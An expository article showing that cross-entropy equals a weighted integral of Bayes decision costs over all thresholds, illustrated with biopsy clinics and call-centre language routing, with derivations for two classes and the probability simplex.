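# Cross-entropy as an Average of Decision Costs over All Thresholds

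## Probability forecasts, costs and decision thresholds

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to something that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow or a borrower's default. Cross-entropy measures how well such forecasts matched the outcomes. It is the average, over all cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Machine-learning researchers commonly train classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, to minimise it. Although the formula does not mention users or costs, cross-entropy equals a weighted integral (a sum over a continuous range) of the costs that users would incur if they acted on the forecasts at every possible trade-off between false alarms and misses. The terms needed to explain this result come from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and a medical example illustrates most of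 them.

### One forecast, two clinics

Urologists generally advise a biopsy when a blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen. Only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, so a model that predicts each man's risk could spare many of them a biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Nine of those ten biopsies are unnecessary, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

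Suppose that a clinic called North follows this doctor. Another clinic, South, has older patients, doubts the value of early detection and accepts at most five biopsies per cancer found, which means it considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Both clinics receive a forecast that the same man has a 15% probability of high-grade cancer. North orders the biopsy and South does not, and both decisions are right given each clinic's costs.

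More generally, we can scale the costs so that a false alarm (a biopsy when there is no cancer) costs c and a miss (no biopsy when there is cancer) costs 1 − c.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0 | c |
| No biopsy | 1 − c | 0 |

North has c = 0.1 and South has c = 0.2. If the probability of cancer is p, a biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and leaving the man alone has an expected cost of p(1 − c). The biopsy has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)c < p(1 − c). Multiplying out gives c − pc < p − pc, which simplifies to p > c. The number c is therefore both the cost of a false alarm and the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. For the man with a 15% probability of cancer, the expected costs with and without a biopsy are 0.085 and 0.135 for North, and 0.17 and 0.12 for South, so a biopsy has the lower expected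 cost for North but not for South.

The table covers nearly every two-way choice. If a false alarm costs A and a miss costs B, in any currency, the threshold is A/(A + B), as Ferrer (2022) derives in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that even a table with four different costs has only one degree of freedom that affects decisions, provided that errors cost more than correct decisions. The table assigns zero to a biopsy that finds cancer, although that biopsy hurts too, because it counts only the costs that perfect foresight would have avoided. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, take this accounting from a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Acting costs c, and failing to act loses 1 if the event occurs. Someone with perfect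 foresight would also pay c when the event occurs, so c can be subtracted from both entries in that column, leaving 0 for acting and 1 − c for failing to act.

Thresholds depend on both facts and values. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, treatment breaks even at a risk of 10%, and a drug twice as effective would break even at 5%. Doctors and patients have to judge how bad the two harms are, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes that judgement as typically subjective, varying from one clinician or patient to the next. Published thresholds vary too. For tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at raised risk, Flores and colleagues list thresholds of 1.66% in older standards, 2% in much of the literature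 and 3% from the US Preventive Services Task Force. A woman with an estimated risk of 2.5% should take the drug under the first two thresholds but not the third.

Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, corresponds to c = 1/2. Both errors then cost one half, so the average cost is half the error rate. If 10% of the men at a clinic have high-grade cancer, a clinic that never does a biopsy is 90% accurate. Accuracy suits North poorly, because North regards a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but it is the usual measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy.

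### Class frequencies

Users also see different populations. Suppose 10% of the men in the population used to build the model have high-grade cancer, compared with 20% of South's older patients. Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds, p/(1 − p). A man's odds of cancer equal the odds in his population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of his test results if he has cancer divided by their probability if he does not. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds and turns the multiplication into addition.

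A forecast of 15% means odds of 0.176. It is based on population odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, so the man's likelihood ratio is about 1.59. At South the population odds are 1 to 4, so the same test results give odds of 0.397, or a probability of 28%. South should now order the biopsy even though its costs have not changed.

South could also leave the forecasts uncorrected and move its cut-off. A corrected probability of 20% corresponds to an uncorrected 10%, so South would act on the model's output exactly as North does, despite having different costs and patients. Ferrer shows that this is because only one number matters for the decision, the cost of a false alarm times the frequency of healthy men, divided by the cost of a miss times the frequency of cancer. For North this is (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 × 0.1) = 1, and for South it is (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.2) = 1. A setting of error costs and class frequencies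 is called an operating point. The correction assumes, as Elkan states explicitly, that test results among men with cancer have the same distribution in both populations, and that the same is true among men without cancer. If age alters the test results themselves, the correction fails.

From here on the frequencies stay fixed and both clinics see similar men, so that an operating point is simply a threshold c.

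### Measuring the forecasts

Forecasts are calibrated if, among cases given the same probability, the event occurs with that frequency. Suppose that the model gave 100 men a 15% probability of high-grade cancer and that 25 of them turned out to have it. These forecasts are not calibrated, because the observed frequency was 25%.

The Bayes decision is the action with the lowest expected cost if the forecast is taken as true. South therefore orders no biopsies for the 100 men. Each of the 25 men with cancer then incurs a threshold loss, the cost of one case at one threshold, of 0.8. The total is 20, or 0.20 per man, and this average is South's Bayes expected cost. If the model had forecast 25%, South would have ordered 100 biopsies, 75 of them unnecessary at 0.2 each, for an average of 0.15 per man. The difference of 0.05 is South's excess cost, which is the Bayes expected cost minus the cost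 that the true probabilities would have given. North orders a biopsy for everyone on either forecast, at an average cost of 0.075 per man, so its excess cost is zero.

This calculation treats 25% as the true probability for each man, but nobody can know the true probability outside a simulation. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, therefore make every comparison with an explicit reference distribution, a model of the data that the evaluator has chosen to trust. The Bayes expected cost can be calculated without such a model, from forecasts, outcomes and a value of c. Flores and colleagues use "regret" to mean the Bayes expected cost, while other writers use it to mean the excess.

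The log loss for one case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a 15% forecast of cancer, it is 1.90 if the man has cancer and 0.16 if he does not. Cross-entropy is the average log loss over a set of cases, here 0.596. The true probabilities would have given 0.562. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the expected log loss of the forecast minus that of the true probabilities, here 0.034. For two classes, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1.

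| Average per man | Forecast 15% | Forecast 25% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at North (c = 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Cost at South (c = 0.2) | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.596 | 0.562 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.1975 | 0.1875 | 0.010 |

Calibration alone is a poor substitute for these measures. If 10% of the men in a population have high-grade cancer, a model that gives every man a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing whom to examine. Ferrer and Ramos use this kind of forecaster to argue that calibration metrics should be used to diagnose a model during development, and proper scores to judge its quality.

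### How a decision becomes a score

A score is proper if the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and strictly proper if nothing else does. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the true probability is 25%, an honest forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, while a forecast of 0 has an expected score of only 0.25. A forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by understating the risk.

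The cost table supplies a score without this defect. Let a clinic take the Bayes decision on the forecast, wait for the outcome, and charge the forecaster whatever cost results. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show in one line that this works for any decision problem in which a best action exists, with any number of actions and outcomes. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the forecast, let a(P) and a(Q) be the Bayes decisions for each, and let L(P, a) be the expected cost of action a when P is true. Then:

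L(P, a(Q)) ≥ L(P, a(P))

The left side is the expected charge for forecasting Q, and the right side is the expected charge for forecasting P. The inequality holds because a(P) is defined as the action with the lowest expected charge when P is true. If two actions tie, we can pick either in advance and the argument still holds.

The proof also works for more than two classes. With K classes, a forecast is a vector of K probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such vectors is the simplex. The number of actions can differ from the number of classes. For example, a doctor with two possible diagnoses may operate, send the patient home or order more tests. In *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, Brummer (2010) based evaluation criteria for speaker recognition on proper scores, because the standard evaluations scored only hard decisions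 and so tied each recogniser to one set of costs and class frequencies.

Conversely, according to *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather forecasts, every proper score is the Bayes-decision cost of some cost function, so choosing a score implicitly chooses a cost function. For log loss, the easiest such function to find is log loss itself, which Ferrer and Ramos use with the announcement of a probability vector as the action. The best action is then to announce the forecast one already holds, and the resulting score is log loss again. This is correct, but clinics don't take actions of that kind, so it doesn't explain how log loss relates to decisions such as whether to perform a biopsy.

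### The limits of a single threshold

The score built from North's costs is proper, but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 25%, a forecast of 25% leads North to order the biopsy, at an expected cost of 0.075. Forecasts of 15% and 99% lead to the same biopsy and the same expected cost. All forecasts on the same side of the threshold get the same score, however far they are from the truth, so a modeller who selects models by North's score alone has no reason to prefer a model that forecasts 25% over one that forecasts 99%.

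South would act differently on forecasts of 15% and 25%, because its threshold lies between them. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, make the same point about systems that may withhold an answer for a fixed penalty: a system can perform well under one penalty and badly under another. They propose combining the scores, since a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper. If the true probability is 25%, the forecaster's total expected charge across both clinics is 0.275 for a forecast of 15% and 0.225 for a forecast of 25%. It is also 0.225 for a forecast of 60%, because neither clinic has a threshold between 25% and 60%. Adding a third clinic with a threshold of 40% would give the forecasts of 25% and 60% different expected charges.

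Each additional threshold narrows the bands within which forecasts are interchangeable. Several users often share one forecast, and *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) starts from that case, but a developer may not know who the users are or what their errors cost. The developer can instead penalize the forecaster at every threshold between 0 and 1, using a weight function to set how much each threshold counts in the total. Cross-entropy corresponds to a weight function that is positive everywhere, which makes it strictly proper. This leaves open what a score built from all thresholds covers, and how heavily it counts the decisions that North and South face.

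## Two classes: cross-entropy as an integral over thresholds

North and South have thresholds of 10% and 20%. Suppose there is a clinic for every threshold c between 0 and 1, and all of them receive the same forecasts. Each clinic orders a biopsy when the forecast exceeds c, and incurs a cost of c for an unnecessary biopsy and 1 − c for a missed cancer. If we multiply each clinic's average cost by 1/(c(1 − c)) and integrate over c from 0 to 1, the result is exactly the cross-entropy of the forecasts.

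### Deriving the identity

Let q be the forecast probability of an event, and first suppose the event does not happen. A clinic with threshold c below q acts on the forecast and raises a false alarm, at cost c. Clinics with higher thresholds do not act and have no cost. Multiplying the cost c by the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives 1/(1 − c), and integrating this from 0 to q gives −ln(1 − q), which is the log loss of the forecast in this case.

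If the event happens, clinics with thresholds below q have acted correctly and incur no cost. Clinics with higher thresholds have failed to act and incur a cost of 1 − c, where c is the clinic's threshold. Multiplying this cost by the weight gives 1/c, and the integral of 1/c from q to 1 is −ln q, the log loss of a forecast q for an event that happened.

Cross-entropy averages the log loss over cases. The order of averaging and integrating makes no difference, so we can first average the costs over all cases at each threshold. That average is the Bayes expected cost at c. Writing it as B(c), we get:

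cross-entropy = ∫₀¹ B(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc

We can check this with the 100 men who had a forecast of 15%, of whom 25 had high-grade cancer. Clinics with thresholds below 15% order a biopsy for everyone and incur a cost of c for each of the 75 men without cancer, so B(c) = 0.75c. Clinics with thresholds above 15% order none and incur a cost of 1 − c for each of the 25 men with cancer, so B(c) = 0.25(1 − c). After weighting, the lower thresholds contribute 0.122 and the higher ones 0.474. The sum is 0.596, which matches the cross-entropy calculated with logarithms.

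The identity holds for any set of forecasts and outcomes, even if the forecasts are uncalibrated and nobody knows the true probabilities. The assumptions are that each user takes the forecast at face value, applies the threshold that matches their own costs, and decides each case separately. A clinic that can do only twenty biopsies a month violates the last assumption, because its decision about one man depends on the forecasts for the others.

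The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, and its integral is infinite. The weighted cost usually stays finite because one kind of error has a cost close to 0 at each end. At a threshold of 0.001, for example, a false alarm costs 0.001, and a weight of about 1,001 raises this only to about 1. But if the forecast is exactly 0 and the event happens, every clinic misses it, including those with thresholds close to 0, where a miss costs almost 1, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from a comparison of systems that forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's system had an infinite average log loss, so at least one of its forecasts of 0 or 1 must have been wrong. Its Brier score of 0.184 was still better than the 0.193 of a system from Trinity College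 Dublin.

### Thresholds measured in log-odds

The weight becomes simpler if we measure thresholds in log-odds, t = ln(c/(1 − c)). The derivative of t with respect to c is 1/(c(1 − c)), so dc/(c(1 − c)) is simply dt. Substituting this into the identity removes the weight:

cross-entropy = ∫ B dt, for t from −∞ to ∞

Here B is the Bayes expected cost at the threshold whose log-odds are t. Equal distances in log-odds therefore get equal weight. In log-odds, North's threshold is −2.20, South's is −1.39, and a threshold of one half is 0. The thresholds from 1% to 10% span 2.40 units of log-odds and those from 10% to 50% span 2.20, so the first range gets slightly more weight even though it covers fewer percentage points.

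The weight on a threshold depends on the scale used for the costs. The costs here always add up to 1, but other scales lead to the same decisions. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) also writes proper scores as integrals over log-odds thresholds, with a cost of 1 + e⁻ᵗ for a miss and 1 + eᵗ for a false alarm. These equal 1/c and 1/(1 − c). For South they are 5 and 1.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, so a miss is still four times as bad as a false alarm. These costs already include the factor 1/(c(1 − c)), so cross-entropy is their plain average over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone who says that log loss gives a threshold a large weight is assuming a cost scale, usually the one on which the two costs add up to 1.

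### A forecast of 0.9 for an event that does not happen

The Brier score is also an integral over thresholds, with a constant weight of 2. If the event does not happen, the score is the integral of 2c from 0 to q, which is q². If it happens, the score is the integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². Each is the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that does not happen. The log loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303 and the Brier score is 0.81. Every user with a threshold below 0.9 raises a false alarm, and the table shows how both scores are divided among these users.

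| Thresholds | Contribution to log loss | Contribution to Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All (before rounding) | 2.303 | 0.81 |

Thresholds up to 0.5 contribute 0.693 to the log loss and 0.25 to the Brier score, about three tenths of each total. The scores differ more between 0.8 and 0.9, where thresholds contribute 30% of the log loss but only 21% of the Brier score. The Brier score weights all users' thresholds equally, while the log loss gives heavy weight to those near 0 and 100%, a contrast that Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) describe for thunderstorm forecasts in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*.

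### Every proper score has a weight function

We can replace 1/(c(1 − c)) with any other nonnegative weight function w(c). The result is a weighted sum of proper scores, so it is also proper. Conversely, apart from some irregular cases, every proper score for two classes is an integral of this kind, and the score's formula determines the weight.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short proof for smooth scores. Let L₁(q) be the loss from a forecast q when the event happens, and L₀(q) the loss when it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q). A proper score has its lowest expected loss at q = p, so the slope there must be zero:

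pL₁′(p) + (1 − p)L₀′(p) = 0

Rearranging gives L₀′(p)/p = −L₁′(p)/(1 − p). Let w(p) stand for this common value. Then L₀′(c) = c·w(c) and −L₁′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c). If a perfect forecast has a loss of zero, integration gives:

L₀(q) = ∫ c·w(c) dc, for c from 0 to q

L₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc, for c from q to 1

The first line sums the costs of false alarms over all thresholds below the forecast, and the second sums the costs of misses over all thresholds above it. Log loss and the Brier score are the special cases already derived.

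The equation for w(p) can also be used to test whether a score is proper, because the two ratios must be equal. For the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, they are 1/p and 1/(1 − p), which are equal only at p = 1/2, so the score is not proper. Buja and colleagues apply the test to all positive powers of the absolute difference and find that only the square, which is the Brier score, passes. Both of its ratios are 2, so w(p) = 2. Log loss also passes, with both ratios equal to 1/(p(1 − p)).

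The weight w(p) is also minus the second derivative of the minimum expected loss H(p), which is the expected loss when the forecaster states the true probability p. Since H(p) = pL₁(p) + (1 − p)L₀(p), its first derivative is L₁(p) − L₀(p) plus pL₁′(p) + (1 − p)L₀′(p), and the last two terms sum to zero because the loss is proper. The second derivative is therefore L₁′(p) − L₀′(p) = −(1 − p)w(p) − p·w(p) = −w(p).

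At a single threshold c, a user who knows the true probability pays the smaller of p(1 − c) and (1 − p)c. As p goes from 0 to 1, this cost rises linearly to a peak at p = c and then falls linearly to 0, so its graph is shaped like a tent. Adding up weighted tents with peaks at all the thresholds produces a curved dome. The second derivative measures how sharply the dome bends at each point, which depends on the weight of the tents that peak there. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, derive the integral from Taylor's theorem and trace this way of building curves out of tents to a 1954 work by Temple.

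The rule gives the weights of four common scores. Boosting builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. Its score in the table is the one Buja and colleagues obtain by rewriting its usual loss in terms of probabilities.

| Score | Minimum expected loss H(p) | Weight at threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Brier score | p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Boosting loss | 2√(p(1 − p)) | 1/(2(c(1 − c))^(3/2)) |
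| Error rate | the smaller of p and 1 − p | all the weight, 2, at c = 1/2 |

Because the weight is a constant 2, the Brier score is twice the plain average of the Bayes expected costs over evenly spread thresholds. For the forecast of 0.9, that average is 0.405, half the Brier score of 0.81. Flores and colleagues use the same cost table but leave out the factor of 2 when they equate the Brier score with the average cost. This doesn't change the ranking of models, but reading a Brier score as an average cost overstates the cost by a factor of two.

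Conventions vary in other works. Buja and colleagues list a weight of 1 for squared error, although their formula gives 2. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the costs instead, with costs of 2c for a false alarm and 2(1 − c) for a miss, so that the plain average equals the Brier score and the cost at a threshold of one half equals the error rate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) uses a Brier score that adds the squared errors for both classes, which makes it twice as large and gives its minimum expected loss a second derivative of −4.

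### Who proved it, and under what conditions

Buja and colleagues name the theorem after Shuford, Albert, Massengill, Savage and Schervish. It began partly in educational testing. In the early 1960s several researchers, among them Toda in Japan and de Finetti in Italy, independently devised ways to get people to state their probabilities honestly. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) studied tests in which students give a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. They wanted scoring systems that reward students most, on average, for stating exactly what they believe. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the necessary and sufficient condition for this and a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such systems.

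In 1971 Savage published a characterisation of proper scores that builds each score from a convex function (a curve that bends upwards) and its tangents. Gneiting and Raftery note that Savage called this characterisation "figurative", and they supply a rigorous version. According to Flores and colleagues, Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution, the rate at which someone would exchange one thing for another. They credit Schervish with recognising that the integral runs over decision problems with different cost ratios, and Shen, in a 2005 thesis, with interpreting the weight as a statement of which thresholds matter to the evaluator.

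Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method for comparing forecasters after a finite number of forecasts. Its special cases include all proper scores and every comparison based on a simple choice between two actions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the H-measure, a classification measure by Hand, as an independent rediscovery of the idea that proper scores are mixtures of cost-weighted errors.

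Gneiting and Raftery's version of Schervish's theorem requires the score to be regular. A score is regular if its losses are bounded below and finite, except that a forecast of exactly 0 may incur an infinite loss when the event happens, and a forecast of exactly 1 when it does not. Log loss is regular, as is every strictly proper score for two classes. The theorem also requires both losses to have no jump at a forecast of 0 and to be left-continuous, which means that the loss at q is the limit of the losses at forecasts just below q. Left-continuity corresponds to the convention that a user whose threshold exactly equals the forecast does not act. Buja and colleagues point out that other conventions work equally well if everyone applies them consistently.

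In this general version the weight can be a measure instead of a function, so it can put a positive amount of weight on a single threshold. The error rate is a score of this kind, and so is North's cost, which has all its weight at 10%. A score is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has positive weight. Log loss meets this condition, but North's cost does not.

The integral can also cover scores that jump in other ways. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, notes that Schervish did this with a countable sum of integrals. Pruss gives a single formula that needs no continuity or derivatives and derives one of the two losses from the other. A designer may choose any loss for events that happen, as long as it is finite for forecasts between 0 and 1 and never rises as the forecast rises. That choice determines the loss for events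 that do not happen, apart from a constant and the value at a forecast of exactly 1. Starting from −ln q, the formula gives −ln(1 − q) plus a constant.

### Excess cost and the thresholds that an error crosses

The KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that predicting the true probabilities would have avoided. It is the integral, over all thresholds, of users' weighted excess costs.

Let p be the true probability and q the forecast. At a threshold that is below both or above both, the forecast leads to the same action as the truth, and the excess cost is zero. At a threshold c between them, the forecast leads to the worse action. The two actions have expected costs of (1 − p)c and p(1 − c), which differ by |p − c|. Weighting this excess cost as before gives:

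KL(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1 − c)) dc, for c between q and p

We can check the formula for a forecast that is too low by writing (p − c)/(c(1 − c)) as p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). Integrating this from q to p gives p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the usual formula for two-class KL divergence. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), which presents Schervish's theorem for philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs, proves the same result for every score that has such an integral, with the score's own weight in place of 1/(c(1 − c)).

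A forecast error therefore causes a loss only at thresholds between the forecast and the true probability. This is why a forecast of 15% for men whose true probability is 25% harmed South, whose threshold is 20%, but not North, whose threshold is 10%. The integral of the weighted loss from 15% to 25% is 0.034, the KL divergence calculated earlier. With a constant weight of 2, the integral is 0.01, which is both the squared error and the excess Brier score. A forecast of 60% for the same men harms neither clinic but has a KL divergence of 0.253, all of it from users with thresholds between 25% and 60%. For example, a clinic with a threshold of 40% would lose 0.15 per man.

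The same reasoning applies to observed outcomes and doesn't require knowing the true probability. If two models give different forecasts for one man, the difference in their log losses comes only from thresholds between the two forecasts. Raising the forecast from 15% to 25% lowers the log loss of a man with cancer by 0.511, because clinics with thresholds between those values now order a biopsy. It raises the log loss of a man without cancer by 0.125, because the same clinics now order an unnecessary one. If the forecast rises this way for 25 men with cancer and 75 without, their average log loss falls by 0.034.

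Savage's tangents show the excess on the dome-shaped curve of minimum expected loss. The tangent at the forecast q has a height at the true probability p equal to the forecast's expected loss, and its vertical distance above the curve at p is the excess. Reid and Williamson identify this distance as a Bregman divergence, a general measure of how far a curve departs from its tangent.

For small errors, Buja and colleagues approximate the excess as half the weight at p times the squared error, which for log loss is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). If the true probability is 25% and the forecast is 24%, both the approximation and the exact value are about 0.00027. For a forecast of 15%, the approximation gives 0.027, while the exact value is 0.034. The approximation is too low because it uses the weight at 25%, and the weight is larger at the thresholds between 15% and 25%.

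*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) studies how to combine two probabilities for the same yes-or-no question. It measures the harm done by an unsuitable rule with both log loss and threshold decisions at different costs. In one of its examples, two sources report 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging gives 0.55, while multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Both results lead to the same action at a threshold of one half, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Multiplying is correct if the sources have independent evidence and started from even odds. The average then has an excess log loss of 0.014, which comes entirely from users with thresholds between 0.55 and 0.63.

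## More than two classes: the integral over the simplex and why it is strict

With two classes, a forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and so is a user's threshold. With K > 2 classes, a forecast is a point in the simplex, the set of all probability vectors, and one number can't describe what errors cost a user. Brummer describes each user by a point in the simplex too. The unweighted average of the users' costs over the simplex is the log loss, for any number of classes.

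### Users as points in the simplex

Suppose a program listens to the start of a phone call and forecasts whether the caller speaks Spanish, German or Czech. Two call centres, East and West, use the forecast to pass each call to an operator who speaks one of these languages. A caller who reaches the wrong operator hangs up, so the loss depends on the caller's language but not on which wrong operator answered.

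A vector a = (a_1, …, a_K) of positive numbers that add up to 1 describes such a user. A right answer costs nothing, and any wrong answer on a case of class i costs

1/((K − 1)a_i)

A small a_i therefore means that errors on class i have a high cost. The family excludes costs that depend on which wrong answer the user gives, and it excludes actions other than naming a class.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
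| Vector a (Spanish, German, Czech) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Cost of losing a Spanish speaker | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Cost of losing a German speaker | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Cost of losing a Czech speaker | 1.50 | 5.00 |

Let q be the forecast. A user who names class j incurs a cost whenever the true class is different, so the expected cost is the sum of q_i/((K − 1)a_i) over all classes i ≠ j. This equals the sum over all classes minus q_j/((K − 1)a_j). The sum over all classes does not depend on j, so the Bayes decision is the class with the largest ratio q_j/a_j.

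If the forecast is 50% Spanish, 30% German and 20% Czech, East's ratios are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so East chooses the Spanish-speaking operator. West's ratios are 0.83, 1 and 2, so West chooses the Czech speaker. The expected cost of that choice is 0.92, compared with 1.42 for the German speaker and 1.50 for the Spanish speaker.

Two common measures belong to this family. The first is the error rate, which is proportional to East's average cost because East treats all errors alike. The second is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within each class, which researchers often use when some classes are rare. Ferrer shows that it is an expected cost in which any error on class i costs 1/(K·P_i), where P_i is the frequency of the class. Apart from a constant factor, these are the costs of a user whose vector a equals the class frequencies. So if 60% of West's callers speak Spanish,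 30% German and 10% Czech, West's decisions minimise its expected balanced error rate. West then chooses the language whose probability has risen by the largest factor above its usual frequency.

For three classes we can draw the simplex as a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one language, and every forecast is a point in the triangle. A user is indifferent between Spanish and German where their ratios are equal, which is on a straight line through the Czech corner and the point a. Only the stretch from a to the side opposite the Czech corner separates the two answers, because on the rest of the line Czech has the largest ratio. Three such segments, one from a to each side, cut the triangle into three regions, one around each corner.

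East's segments meet in the centre of the triangle. West's meet close to the side that joins Spanish and German, so West's Czech region is large. For example, if the forecast gives German probability 0, West answers Czech whenever Czech has a probability above 1/7. The point a corresponds to the threshold on the line. If a forecast falls exactly on a, all three answers have the same expected cost, which is always 1.

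With two classes, a = (c, 1 − c), and the costs are 1/c for a miss and 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm. These costs already include the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a uniform weight over c is equivalent to applying that weight to the unscaled costs.

### Why the uniform average is the log loss

If h is the true class and a is drawn uniformly from the simplex, the average cost over all users is the log loss of the forecast, −ln q_h.

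A user answers correctly when the correct class h has the largest ratio, meaning q_h/a_h is at least q_j/a_j for every other class j. Equivalently, each a_j must be at least a_h·q_j/q_h.

Now fix a_h at some value s. The other components of a share the remaining 1 − s, and the user answers correctly if each of them reaches its minimum, s·q_j/q_h. The minimums add up to s(1 − q_h)/q_h. After we set them aside, the amount left to share out freely is

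1 − s − s(1 − q_h)/q_h = 1 − s/q_h

If 1 − s/q_h is negative, no user with a_h = s answers correctly. Otherwise, the vectors that lead to the correct answer form a smaller copy of the set of all vectors with a_h = s, with size 1 − s/q_h instead of 1 − s. Both sets have K − 2 dimensions, so the ratio of their volumes is ((1 − s/q_h)/(1 − s))^(K − 2).

The probability density of a_h is (K − 1)(1 − s)^(K−2). By the ratio of volumes, the part of it that belongs to users who answer correctly is (K − 1)(1 − s/q_h)^(K−2), and the rest belongs to users who answer wrongly. Each wrong answer costs 1/((K − 1)s). The factor K − 1 cancels, which leaves

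average cost = ∫₀¹ [(1 − s)^(K−2) − (1 − s/q_h)^(K−2)] / s ds

where the second power counts as zero once s exceeds q_h.

This is a Frullani integral, meaning that the integrand is the difference between the same function at two scales, divided by the variable. We cannot integrate the two terms separately from 0 because each integral would be infinite, so we start both at a small number ε and substitute u = s/q_h in the second. The second integral then matches the first, except that it starts at ε/q_h. Subtracting leaves only the integral from ε to ε/q_h. The power is close to 1 there, so this integral is close to that of 1/u over the same range, which is ln(1/q_h). As ε shrinks to zero, the approximation becomes exact, and the average cost is −ln q_h.

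If the forecast gives the true class a probability of exactly 0, no user answers correctly. The second term is then zero and the integral is infinite, as with two classes.

### Checks with two and three classes

For K = 2 both exponents are zero. The bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 when s is below q_h and 1 − 0 = 1 when s is above it, so we integrate 1/s from q_h to 1 and get −ln q_h. This is the same calculation as in the two-class case when the event happened. Tammet and colleagues confirmed the two-class identity numerically by showing that, for every pooling rule in their simulation, the weighted area between the cost curves matched the difference in log loss to four decimal places.

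For K = 3, suppose the caller in the example speaks Czech, which the forecast gave a 20% chance. For s below 0.2, the bracket is (1 − s) − (1 − 5s) = 4s. Dividing by s gives 4, and integrating up to 0.2 gives 0.8. For s above 0.2, the integrand is (1 − s)/s, which contributes ln 5 − 0.8. The sum is ln 5 = 1.609, the log loss of a 20% forecast. The table splits this total among users according to the size of a_h.

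| a_h for Czech | Cost of losing a Czech speaker | Share of all users | Share of all users who answer wrongly | Contribution to log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | over 10 | 9.75% | 1% | 0.200 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 2.5 to 10 | 26.25% | 15% | 0.600 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 39% | 39% | 0.616 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.193 |
| All | | 100% | 80% | 1.609 |

In total, 80% of users answer wrongly and 20%, the probability that the forecast gave to Czech, answer correctly. Integrating the density of users who answer correctly gives q_h for any number of classes, and the same calculation works for every class. So if we spread users evenly over the simplex and the forecast is 50% Spanish, 30% German and 20% Czech, the same percentages of users give each answer.

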